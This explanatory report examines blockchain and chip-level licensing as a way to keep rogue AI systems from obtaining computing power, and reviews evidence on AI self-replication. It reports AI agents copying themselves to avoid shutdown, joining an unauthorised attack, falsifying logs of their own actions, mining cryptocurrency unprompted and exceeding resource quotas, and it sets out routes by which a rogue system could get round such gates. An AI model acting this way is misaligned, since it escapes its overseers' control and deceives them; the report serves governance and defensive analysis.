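# Blockchain-based authorization of AI computing power: designs, threat model and limits

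## What does it mean to control AI computing power through a blockchain?

Blockchain-based authorization of AI computing power is a family of proposals for deciding who may run AI chips, the specialised processors that train and operate AI systems. Under these proposals, a chip, or the company that rents it out, would allow computation only while a shared digital record shows a valid permission. Many computers jointly keep this record, called a ledger or blockchain, so that no single one can alter it unnoticed. One danger the proposals could address is a rogue system, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it and seeks resources to keep running. The reasoning is that such a system could not run if chips did not work without a valid permission. Nobody has publicly shown a complete mechanism of this kind. Its parts come from chip security, cryptography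 and cryptocurrency, and some are much closer to ready than others.

### Why processing power is a point of control

Policy researchers call processing power "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made an early and full case for governing AI through compute. Skilled people build AI models from data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are hard to restrict because they are easy to copy. The US government, for example, tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips are physical objects, so while one customer uses a chip another cannot, and whoever houses it can disconnect it from the network. Sastry and colleagues call this excludability. They add that compute is detectable, because large AI clusters fill large buildings and draw a lot of power; that it is quantifiable, because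 anyone can count chips and look up their speed; and that very few firms make the chips.

Quantifiability is easy to show. Suppose a data centre asks to run 1,000 chips for a day, and the chips are Nvidia H100s, which perform at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. The day's work then comes to no more than

1,000 chips × 86,400 seconds × 10^15 operations per second ≈ 8.6 × 10^22 operations.

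The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) discusses this threshold and its weaknesses. The data centre would need about 116 days at full speed to reach the threshold. A permission can therefore state an amount of computation, and a regulator can add up the amounts.

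A cluster of a thousand chips is harder to detect reliably. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellite surveillance is reliable for facilities above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A thousand chips draw about a tenth of that and could sit in an ordinary-looking building. Much of the appeal of a control inside the chip is that nobody has to find the building if the chip halts without a licence. The control has to be added at the factory, which is easier to arrange because so few companies make advanced chips and the equipment and memory they require. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

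Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's total at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, so the 1,000-chip request is for about one 20,000th of the total.

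The case for controlling compute has a weakness that matters particularly for rogue systems. Sastry and colleagues argue mostly about training, which takes thousands of chips in one place. Running a copy of a finished model takes far less, and they concede that finding every computer doing so would be extremely difficult. A rogue system needs compute to run before it needs any for training. Algorithms also improve, so a fixed amount of compute yields a more capable system each year. Control over compute therefore constrains a large or growing rogue system much more than a small one.

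### Signing, recording and agreeing on a request

The data centre's request is a short message that gives the number of chips (1,000), their serial numbers and the duration (24 hours). To show where the message came from, the data centre adds a digital signature. It holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. If someone changes 1,000 to 9,000 on the way, the check fails. The signature proves who sent the message and that it arrived intact, but not that the request is sensible or true.

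The signed request then goes onto the ledger. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, explains that computers called nodes gather messages into blocks, each of which carries a hash of the block before it. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint that a standard function computes from data of any length; even the smallest change in the data gives a completely different fingerprint. Anyone who later edits the data centre's request therefore breaks the link to the blocks that follow. The primer calls blockchains "tamper evident and tamper resistant" rather than using the more common term "immutable". Its wording is more accurate because the newest blocks can change.

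Recent entries can change because the nodes have to agree on which block comes next, a process called consensus. On Bitcoin, nodes compete to solve a computational puzzle. On other ledgers, nodes that have locked up currency as a deposit get preference, or approved nodes take turns. Two nodes sometimes publish rival blocks at nearly the same time, one containing the approval for the 1,000 chips and one without it, and the network drops whichever branch falls behind. An approval in the dropped block goes back into the queue. Finality is the point after which, under the ledger's own security assumptions, no such reversal can happen. On some ledgers, a reversal only becomes less likely as blocks are added, so users wait for several more blocks before they rely on an entry. A data centre that powers up its chips too early may lose its approval in a reversal.

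Anyone may help maintain a public ledger such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, whereas only named organisations, such as nine national regulators, maintain a permissioned ledger. Permissioned ledgers usually reach agreement faster and with fewer resources, since the members know one another and can expel any that cheat, but everyone else has to trust the members. Those who maintain a ledger need not be those who approve requests. For example, a public ledger can hold a rule that only those nine regulators can satisfy.

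Such a rule would be a smart contract, a program stored on the ledger that all the computers maintaining it run with the same result. For the data centre, the contract might record an approval if at least five of the nine regulators agree and the month's total stays within quota. The contract could count separate signatures, or the regulators could use a threshold signature. In that case the signing key exists only as nine shares, and any five holders can together produce one valid signature without assembling the key. A thief with four shares cannot sign anything, and if four shares are lost, the holders of the other five can still sign. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies already use threshold signing to guard cryptocurrency.

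The regulators may want better evidence about the machines than the data centre's own claims. Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which device it is and which software it runs. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's owner. Nvidia's H100 has one, so each of the 1,000 chips could provide signed evidence of its identity and its firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages it. Allen and colleagues explain that the server versions of this technology defend against hostile software but gave up resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed. This matters here because the owner of a data centre has physical access to everything in it.

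The data centre also has secrets, such as its customers and the size of its fleet. It could use a zero-knowledge proof, a short proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true, to show that the request keeps it within its quota without disclosing what else it is running. These proofs work well for small pieces of arithmetic but are still far too slow for AI workloads. Allen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a proof for a model of about 18 million parameters took around a minute on a powerful server, and leading models are many thousands of times larger.

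### The four parts of a gate

A gate is a mechanism that lets a chip or service compute only with valid permission. Every gate has four parts: a decision, a record, delivery and enforcement.

People or institutions make the decision. The nine regulators look at who is asking and why, and five of them sign. The contract can confirm that the five signatures are valid, but no cryptography can confirm that the five regulators were right or that the customer wasn't a rogue system posing as an ordinary company.

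Next the contract writes the approval to the ledger, and everyone waits for finality. Allen and colleagues name two properties that make a ledger useful as infrastructure. Consistency means every reader gets the same finalised record, so the data centre can't show an auditor one approval and a regulator another. Availability means valid messages eventually get onto the ledger. For a gate, availability matters most when the regulators want to withdraw permission, because an attacker who can keep the withdrawal off the ledger can keep the chips running.

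The system must then deliver the approval from the ledger to the chips. A server could monitor the ledger and send each chip a licence, a signed message that allows a limited time or amount of computation. The licence must contain a nonce, a number that the chip generates for that request and uses only once; otherwise the data centre could reuse an old licence on the same chip. Alternatively, a light client, a small program that checks the ledger's entries without storing the whole ledger, could run in the chip or beside it. This removes the need to trust the server, but the hardware has to do more work.

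In the enforcement step, the chip, or the software that allocates machines to customers, checks the licence, starts a counter, and stops the work when the counter runs out. If the regulators withdraw permission one hour into a 24-hour licence that cannot be interrupted, the chips keep running for another 23 hours. The revocation delay is the time between the decision to withdraw permission and the last affected chip stopping. One-hour licences would reduce it to about an hour, plus any delay added by the ledger and the network. But they would require 24,000 deliveries a day for the 1,000 chips, and each failed delivery would stop legitimate work.

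### Where the ledger's reach ends

When a smart contract withdraws permission from 1,000 AI chips, it changes only an entry in the ledger. The chips are physical machines with a power supply, and they keep running unless something in or around them checks the ledger and acts on what it finds. Similarly, a land register settles who owns a house but does not keep squatters out. Experience with digital money, which made smart contracts well known, can mislead here because a coin exists only in the ledger, so changing the ledger transfers the coin.

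The contract also can't check its inputs against the outside world. Yaga and colleagues point out that a contract can work only with data that someone passes to it, because all the nodes must arrive at the same result. A service that brings in outside facts, called an oracle, can guarantee that a figure came from a particular source, but not that the figure is correct. If the data centre reports 1,000 running chips when 1,400 are running, the contract uses 1,000 in its calculations.

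Designers can't avoid this by moving the AI work onto the ledger. *Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence* (Witt, Fortes and colleagues, 2024) explains why. On Ethereum, every node has to receive and verify every block, and a block holds only kilobytes of data and appears every 12 seconds. Most on-ledger programs also use whole numbers so that every node gets the same result, while AI training depends on floating-point arithmetic. The day's work of 1,000 chips therefore has to happen on machines that the ledger does not run.

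A chip therefore follows a contract only if someone has built or configured it to do so. A chip maker could add a circuit that halts the processor without a licence, firmware could do the checking, or a cloud company could program its systems to assign machines only when the ledger shows an approval. The cloud check is the easiest to introduce, but the company can have its staff remove it at any time. A circuit is much harder to remove, but it can only be introduced with a new generation of chips.

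### Gates and rental markets

Most existing projects that connect blockchains with AI chips have nearly the opposite aim. On networks such as Akash and io.net, owners of idle GPUs (graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip) rent them out, and smart contracts handle the terms and payment without an intermediary. *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such projects, lists access without anyone's permission among their main features. If the data centre put its 1,000 chips on a market like this, the contract would check that the customer had paid but would not require approval from five regulators.

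Rental markets and authorization gates differ in engineering as much as in purpose. An owner joins a rental market to earn money, and the GPU works just as well after the owner leaves. An authorization gate has to stop owners who want to run their chips without permission. The success of rental markets shows that smart contracts can coordinate hardware belonging to strangers, but it is poor evidence that they can prevent anyone from using hardware. The markets might also give a rogue AI system a way to rent compute.

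### What is deployed, prototyped and only proposed

Several parts of a gate are already in daily commercial use. Ledgers and smart contracts run continuously, and threshold signing protects money. Cloud companies routinely suspend accounts and restrict access to chips. Nvidia made the H100's confidential-computing mode, which includes attestation, generally available in June 2024. Intel sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence, under the name Intel On Demand.

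Prototypes are scarcer. Developers have produced zero-knowledge proofs for small AI models, including one that drives a trading bot. For hardware, Ansari provides the most systematic inventory, grading 20 mechanisms for governing AI compute on a four-step scale. Cloud access control gets the top grade, "currently deployable". Chip registries, and licence checks that build on today's commercial attestation, get the next grade down because they need engineering but no basic research. Ansari classes hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licences as plausible ideas without a working prototype.

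The lowest grade, "speculative", goes to multiparty cryptographic control, in which a training run starts only after several parties have signed. Sastry and colleagues had listed the idea in 2024, and it is the closest match to the five-of-nine decision. Threshold signing is already available commercially, but the idea remains speculative because nobody has built a cluster of AI chips that requires those signatures before it starts a training run.

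*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more hopeful. It describes much of the functionality as already widely deployed and estimates that leading firms could add adequate security in 18 months to four years. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), by contrast, treats chip licensing as absent from current hardware. The two disagree less than this suggests, because CNAS is referring to components, such as the iPhone's blocking of unauthorised applications and Google's remote checks that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised. CNAS also says that commercial versions of these technologies typically offer no defence against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. In April 2026, more than two years after the CNAS estimate, Ansari still placed the finished product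 in the research stage.

The ledger side has advanced no further within AI. In August 2026, Allen and colleagues found that mainstream AI developers had not yet adopted decentralised governance to any real extent. Data centres also keep installing chips that have no licence check, and one can't be added during a chip's service life unless the chip already carries suitable firmware.

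## How could a rogue AI system obtain computing power, and which routes would a gate close?

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and ordinary software that runs it. To keep running outside its developer's control, a rogue system needs a copy of those weights, a machine whose chips have enough memory to hold them, and a way to keep using that machine. Renting the machine can be cheap. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran the freely downloadable model Qwen3.6-27B on one Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. At that price, running one copy continuously costs roughly $8,800 to $17,500 a year. The strongest models may need much more hardware, and their developers keep the weights on their own servers, so a rogue system built on one of them would have to steal its own weights or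 use a weaker model.

A rogue AI system could get computing power by five routes: using its developer's machines beyond what anyone authorised, renting from a cloud company, renting on a public blockchain market, taking over other people's machines, or getting humans to supply chips. A gate could be placed at the chip, at the cloud account or in a market's rental contract. Of these, only the cloud account has working checks today, and they don't use a ledger.

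### How well AI systems copy themselves

Most of these routes depend on the system installing a working copy of itself somewhere new. In late 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran early tests of the whole process, telling two systems built on openly available models from Meta and Alibaba to replicate themselves. The Meta-based system succeeded in five of ten trials and the Alibaba-based system in nine of ten, according to *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the same group tested 32 systems ten times each and counted a success only if the copy ran separately from the original and answered queries. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters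 to 70% for one with 123 billion.

The experiment did not test whether a system could obtain a machine, the step that matters most for a gate. Each system copied itself onto a target it could already access, a walled-off software environment on a physical server in the laboratory. Pan and colleagues chose mainly open models because copying an agent that relies on a proprietary model reached over the internet leaves the model behind. The developer can then stop the original and the copy together by switching off one server.

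A system that can copy itself also will not necessarily do so. Pan and colleagues did see cases in which a system copied itself without being told to, after it came across plans to shut it down while working on an unrelated task, but they had designed the scenario to invite this. Air and colleagues conclude that such behaviour usually follows specific triggers, and they report that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. They also point out that developers have relaxed their rules on replication. OpenAI no longer makes a release depend on replication ability, and Anthropic dropped it in 2026 from the thresholds that call for its stricter safeguards.

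### The developer's own machines

An agent working inside an AI company may be able to obtain computing power using only the access its job gives it. The best evidence on this route comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents "plausibly" had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. This is a judgement about what agents could have done early in 2026, not a report of a deployment that METR had caught. Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the charity 80,000 Hours, names acquiring more compute as a goal that such a deployment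 might pursue.

AI agents have used computers in ways nobody authorised. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated during a cybersecurity test, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. The investigation did not cover a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the company described at the Black Hat security conference. In a smaller case, described in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025), researchers at Alibaba discovered that an agent they were developing had started mining cryptocurrency without being instructed to.

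A gate would not have prevented the start of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI launched the agents itself for a planned test, so any licence on the chips they ran on would have been valid. The same is true of the mining agent at Alibaba, which was already running on a machine its developers had given it.

A quota could do more about a more ordinary case, in which an agent takes extra machines because its task seems to require them. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, in which over half the models tested tried to replicate themselves under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a newer, similar test in which an agent must keep a service running while an automated process periodically shuts down parts of it to reclaim resources. One risk under study is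 that the agent ignores its resource quota.

Suppose a company has licences for 1,000 chips and normally uses 950. An agent could quietly use the other 50 without breaking any rule the gate could enforce. It couldn't start an unlicensed chip, and it couldn't raise the limit because outside regulators have to sign. A chip gate therefore limits this route only to the company's quota, and companies will want slack in their quotas because demand for computing varies from day to day.

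### Renting from a cloud company

To rent from a cloud company, a rogue system needs money, an account and usually a way past an identity check. Getting the money may be the easier part. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Terminal of Truths that received a cryptocurrency wallet and promoted a token in it until the holding was worth over $1 million. A million dollars would rent between 57 and 114 A100s for a year, although selling that much of a novelty token would probably bring in less than its quoted price.

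The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can replicate themselves with RepliBench, a set of 20 tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025. It divides replication into obtaining weights, obtaining compute, copying onto that compute, and staying there. The tasks include buying compute from a cloud provider and passing the "know your customer" checks that financial services require. The RepliBench paper reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 tests. On 11 of the tests, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. Models were better at getting money and compute than at copying themselves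 onto the machines and staying there.

Allen and colleagues note that the RepliBench models particularly struggled with identity verification. This is consistent with AISI's high scores for obtaining compute, because a model can average a high score across several tasks while usually failing one of them, and AISI stresses that its tasks are simplified versions of real ones. But the identity check may not be a lasting barrier. The models that struggled with it are more than a year old, and a system that can't pass a check may still be able to use the account of someone who has.

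The evidence on how far along this route AI systems are is inconclusive. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". Only two of the studies, Pan and colleagues' and RepliBench, examined it, and their findings pointed in opposite directions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of autonomous replication, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

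A gate at the cloud account fits the rental route best, because the rogue system has to sign up as a new customer and somebody has to approve it before it gets any chips. But regulators can't hold a five-of-nine vote on every customer who wants one chip for an afternoon, so a workable scheme would exempt small rentals or approve them automatically. A single A100 is enough to run a model like Qwen3.6-27B, so either way the scheme would let through the rentals that a small rogue system needs. The gate would then restrict the system when it tried to grow, provided that the system could not spread its rentals over many accounts in different names.

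A chip gate adds little protection when a rogue AI rents computing power from a cloud company. The company holds the licences for its whole fleet, and a chip halts only if the company's licence lapses, regardless of who the tenant is. Designers could tie each licence to a named tenant, but the chip would still rely on the cloud company to identify that tenant.

### Renting on a public market

Public GPU markets such as Akash, io.net and Theta compete with cloud companies mainly on price. Allen and colleagues note that in late 2025 Theta advertised savings of 50 to 70% on A100s and H100s, and Akash reported average savings of 70 to 85% compared with Amazon's cloud. The main drawback is slow communication between machines, which belong to different owners and connect over the public internet. This hampers training a large model across many machines but hardly matters for a copy that fits on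 one. The markets therefore suit a small rogue system much better than a large one.

A buyer needs cryptocurrency but doesn't have to identify itself if the contract checks only payment. Marino and Juels argue that this creates a different kind of danger, and they raise three concerns. The first is autonomy: no bank or government stands in the middle of a cryptocurrency payment, so an agent's transactions are hard to stop and harder to reverse. The second is anonymity, because it is difficult to link a ledger address to a particular agent, or even to tell that an AI controls it. The third is automaticity, meaning that a smart contract pays out as soon as its conditions are met, which lets a supplier deal with a buyer it neither knows nor trusts. An agent could earn money through ordinary trading that looks like everyone else's and spend it on compute from a seller who doesn't know the customer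 is an AI.

This is a position paper, and its evidence consists of a few mishaps. In one, an agent meant to tip somebody $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Agents evidently already control large sums, and some handle them badly.

Allen and colleagues extend the argument to "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down and which may hold their own wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Somebody might release such an agent on purpose, or an agent built to provide a service might escape its confines and replicate. They also see a legal gap, because US financial rules apply mostly to businesses that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and an agent that keeps its own keys and pays other agents directly need not use one. It is also unclear whom the law would hold responsible if no human directs the payments. Allen and colleagues leave open how to detect and stop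 these agents. They discuss safeguards such as spending caps and automatic suspensions, but these restrain an agent only if its owner has installed them, and a rogue system could open a wallet without them.

Such agents may well be easier to stop than their name suggests. New payment systems for agents, such as x402, which lets websites charge software directly, run overwhelmingly on stablecoins, tokens that hold a fixed value against the dollar. Circle and Tether, which issue the main stablecoins, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions authorities ask. Marino and Juels acknowledge this, and add that exchanges often check identities when customers turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money and that public ledgers leave a trail for investigators. A system that rents its machine by the hour would lose it soon after its tokens were frozen.

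But the issuer has to know which address to freeze, and anonymity makes that hard to find out. A careful agent could also use a token without a central issuer, or an exchange with weak identity checks. Marino and Juels observe that money launderers still favour stablecoins, which suggests that freezing is useful but can be evaded in many ways.

A gate at the market would add a condition to the rental contract that a machine can be rented only with approval recorded on the ledger. This is technically feasible, since contracts on these markets already manage access to compute and enforce agreements automatically, as Lui and colleagues describe. But anyone can publish a similar contract on a public ledger without the condition, and sellers would have a reason to switch to it because they earn money from every buyer. A chip gate would be harder to avoid, because the owner needs a licence for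 the chip whichever market it is listed on. An owner could still obtain the licence for personal use and then rent the chip out, but regulators would at least know whom to pursue.

### Taking over other people's machines

An AI system that breaks into a machine needs neither money nor an identity. In May 2026, Air and colleagues showed that AI agents could replicate a model this way, at least when the targets were easy. In more than 1,000 runs, they told agents to break into a test machine and set up a working copy of a model on it. Allen and colleagues wrote that August that replication onto outside infrastructure was still out of reach, but they relied on RepliBench results from 2025.

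Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 33%, up from 6% for Opus 4 and 0% for GPT-5, both from 2025. The Claude and GPT agents installed the weights of an open model because they had no access to their own. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied its own weights, succeeded in 33% of runs. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and its rate falls to about 15% if refusals count as failures. In a separate trial, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human involvement after the first instruction.

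The targets were much easier to attack than real ones. Each had a single simple weakness and no defences, and the agents knew where to look. A real target would also need to have suitable GPUs, which few internet-facing servers do. Air and colleagues think finding machines that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck. Intrusion is also harder because most of the world's AI compute belongs to five large technology companies, which have security staff and an interest in knowing what their chips are doing.

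A chip gate offers little protection once an intruder has broken in, because the rightful owner has already obtained the licence. If the key that signs licence requests is on a machine the intruder controls, the intruder can request more licences. If the key is kept elsewhere and a person has to approve each request, the intruder can use only the time left on the current licence and on any licences the owner later requests for legitimate work.

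Withdrawing permission helps only after somebody notices the intrusion. Each copy in Air and colleagues' experiments took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect a breach. In 10 days, a one-hour licence would renew 240 times, each time at the owner's routine request. Short licences make revocation take effect sooner, but they don't shorten the time before anyone decides to revoke, which is most of the problem with stolen machines.

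### Getting people to supply chips

A rogue system could also get computing power through humans, by hiring someone to set up a server, persuading a sympathiser, or offering a reward to strangers. Marino and Juels expect contracts that pay automatically to help with recruitment, because helpers would not have to worry about being cheated. Allen and colleagues describe "rogue smart contracts" that would pay for crimes, with an AI model judging whether someone had done the job. They suggest that the companies running such models could refuse to provide these judgements. So far, this route is supported mostly by argument. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence on AI persuasion as "weakly plausible", and neither Marino and Juels nor Allen and colleagues document a rogue system that acquired chips through a human helper.

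People might also choose to run a self-replicating agent. Air and colleagues take this possibility at least as seriously as an AI acting on its own initiative, and think that criminals and state-aligned groups both have motives to do it. The smaller models in the study fit on high-end gaming hardware, which a gate for data-centre chips might not cover.

A chip gate is most effective against a helper with stolen or smuggled chips. The helper isn't entitled to a licence for those chips, and without one they halt wherever they are. But a helper who bought chips legally can apply for a licence like any other owner and lie about the purpose, which regulators might detect but the chip can't.

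### When the host already holds a licence

The hardest case for any gate is a rogue system running inside a workload that has a valid licence. Suppose an agent doing legitimate work in the data centre with 1,000 approved chips diverts 20 of them to a project of its own. Five regulators signed the approval, the ledger records it accurately, the licences are authentic, and every chip is counting correctly. Every part of the gate works, but the diversion goes through because the gate checks only whether the chips are permitted to run, not what the agent intends to do with them.

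Attestation solves only part of the problem. A chip can report a fingerprint of the software it is running, which would expose an operator who swapped the approved program for another. But Allen and colleagues explain that a fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows the code behind it. An agent with secret code can prove that a certain program ran, but not that the program is trustworthy. The paper discusses a remedy in which an AI model inspects the code inside a trusted execution environment and publishes a score, and it raises the question of whether such an audit could withstand code written to deceive it. Even if the audit were perfect, an approved model running approved software may still be rogue, because an agent's behaviour comes largely from its weights and from the material it reads as it works, which a code audit does not cover.

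Regulators could ask for records of what the chips have been doing, but AI agents might falsify them. In the July incident, METR found that agents had researched ways to alter the transcripts of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. A gate that relied on activity logs would need to collect them somewhere the agents couldn't reach.

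Narrower permissions would help more. A licence could cover a particular job instead of a building full of chips, leave little spare capacity, and expire when the job ended. The agent with its 20 diverted chips would then lose its permission unless it could attach itself to the next job. But honest users would need a new approval for every change of plan, and developers who run tens of thousands of agents in one experiment change plans constantly.

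In this case, a gate would give regulators a way to stop the chips after someone outside the gating system has raised the alarm. A developer can ordinarily shut down its own machines, so this matters when the rogue system has got into the developer's controls or the developer doesn't want to act. If regulators know which 20 of the 1,000 chips the rogue system is using, they can withdraw only those chips' licences. Otherwise, they have to either stop all 1,000, which halts legitimate work on the other 980, or wait while investigators try to identify the 20.

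The table assumes that each gate works as designed and that the chips in question fall under it.

| Route | Evidence so far | Gate at the chip | Gate at the cloud account | Gate at the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own machines | Unauthorised actions by agents in 2026; METR judged a minimal rogue deployment plausible | Caps the total; misses anything within the quota | No effect on machines the developer owns | No effect |
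| Renting from a cloud company | Rising scores on simplified tests; difficulty with identity checks | Little effect, because the cloud company holds the licence | Stops customers who fail the checks; misses exempt small rentals and borrowed identities | No effect |
| Renting on a public market | Agents already hold wallets; the rest is argument | Stops unlicensed chips; otherwise depends on the owner's honesty | No effect | Works on that market only; sellers can move to another |
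| Taking over other people's machines | Successful copying onto weakly protected test machines | Little effect until someone detects the intrusion | Stops a hijacked account only when it needs a new approval | No effect |
| Getting people to supply chips | Mostly argument | Stops stolen or smuggled chips; misses a licensed owner who lies | Stops only helpers who fail the checks | Stops only helpers without approval, on that market |

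## What has been proposed, and what does the ledger add to ordinary signatures?

A chip can enforce permissions without a blockchain. It needs a stored public key, a circuit that checks signatures, and a rule that it halts when no valid licence arrives. One regulator with the matching private key could then sign every licence from a guarded office, so anyone who proposes a ledger has to explain what it would add. Three proposals, all of which exist only on paper, use a ledger or something modelled on one to help control AI chips. They address different concerns and use the idea in different ways.

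### Tokens that a chip has to burn

*Crypto-fed Computation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes AI chips that would need a steady stream of cryptographic keys. If the keys stopped arriving, the chip would slow to a small fraction of its normal speed or stop. The author wants this to serve as a monitor, a control and an off-switch. Because the chip idles by default, a rogue system could keep running only by also taking over the source of the keys. The author raises the possibility of funding from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit. The post sketches three ways to supply the keys, only one of which uses a ledger.

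In the coin-fed scheme, the chips have a cryptocurrency wallet that holds tokens called COMPUTE. To perform operations, a chip must send a matching number of tokens to an address that nobody controls, which destroys or "burns" them. A supervisor tops up the wallet, and the chips stop when it is empty. If one token buys an hour on one chip, the data centre with 1,000 chips would burn 24,000 tokens a day. A regulator who deposited 6,000 every six hours could stop the work within six hours by skipping a deposit. The ledger keeps the balance, prevents anyone from spending a token twice, and gives the public a running count of the computation.

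The author doubts whether this would work. The burn happens on the ledger, and the chip has to verify it. Someone who controls the chip's network connection could intercept the transaction, keep the tokens and send back a forged confirmation, getting the computation for free. The author hopes good solutions exist but does not offer one.

The signed-message scheme avoids the problem by leaving out the ledger. A separate hardware controller holds its own private key. The chip sends the controller a signed request for a certain number of further operations, and the controller grants or refuses the request. One controller could serve many chips, but the communication software on each chip would have to resist tampering.

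The many-keys scheme is simpler still. The manufacturer chooses a random text and a long list of secret numbers, which serve as keys. It hashes the text together with each key and builds only the text and the hashes into the chip. To unlock a batch of operations, the supervisor supplies a key. The chip hashes it with the text, looks for a match among the stored hashes, and erases the one it finds so that nobody can use the key again. Since nobody can work backwards from a hash to its key, the chip can check keys that its owner can't produce. But the chip leaves the factory with a fixed lifetime. At one key an hour, five years of work would take 43,800 keys, and the chip would have to store about 1.4 megabytes of hashes at the usual 32 bytes each.

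The author also combines the schemes. The chip burns tokens and sends the controller a hash of the burn request, and the controller checks the ledger for the burn before releasing the keys. The chip therefore doesn't have to read the ledger. But a controller that holds the keys can also release them without any burn, which would leave no trace, so the ledger's count is accurate only if the controller is honest.

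The author came close to conceding this in reply to a reader who feared that any "AI safety coin" would end up as a scam. The ledger "would not be integral to the scheme", the author wrote, but it would separate monitoring from control, so that a company's security team could supply the chips with tokens while a government agency with no power over the chips watched the wallet. The author added that it did not matter whether people could trade the token. It matters a good deal if the scheme is meant to stop rogue systems, because AI agents already hold cryptocurrency, and a rogue system could buy permission if COMPUTE were sold on an exchange.

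### Chips that run only certified code

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want the chip to check what it is running as well as whether it may run. This would address a case that an ordinary licence cannot prevent, in which a rogue system runs on chips that have valid permission. Their main mechanism is the "provable contract", secure hardware that allows an action only after checking that it complies with a formal specification. They describe it as a generalised smart contract that would control physical machines such as drones, DNA synthesisers and GPUs.

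The GPU would accept only proof-carrying code, which is software with a mathematical proof that it obeys the specification. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so a small trusted circuit could check proofs written by an untrusted AI system, which could not prove something false however clever it was.

The difficulty is deciding what to prove, because somebody has to specify safe behaviour precisely enough for a machine to check. Tegmark and Omohundro also expected that powerful certified programs would generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models looked too messy to verify. They proposed using AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. The leading AI models are neural networks, so a GPU that applied the rule strictly would not run them until somebody had done this.

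Because the rules would also need to change over time, Tegmark and Omohundro add "meta-contracts", which govern how other contracts are created and amended, for example by setting a voting procedure. In these definitions, the blockchain is a precedent, and the hardware enforces the contracts. They also list blockchains among the systems that need protection from AI, since attempts to formally verify Ethereum were still incomplete in 2023.

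### One signature a week for every chip

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described the clearest use for the ledger in *d/acc* (2025), an essay on steering technology towards defence. His first choice for regulating AI is legal liability. If he became convinced that stronger measures were needed, he would want the ability to cut available computing power by 90 to 99% for one to two years, to give people time to prepare.

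Under Buterin's scheme, each piece of industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. Any of the three could pause the hardware by refusing to sign. Consumer hardware would be exempt, and Buterin sees the nuisance of going online every week as an advantage because it would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to laptops.

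The same signatures would work on every chip in the world because they would not name a device. In the simplest version, the three bodies would sign a message containing only the date of the week. Anyone who had the signed message could share it. Buterin calls this all-or-nothing because the signers would have no practical way to authorize one device without authorizing all of them.

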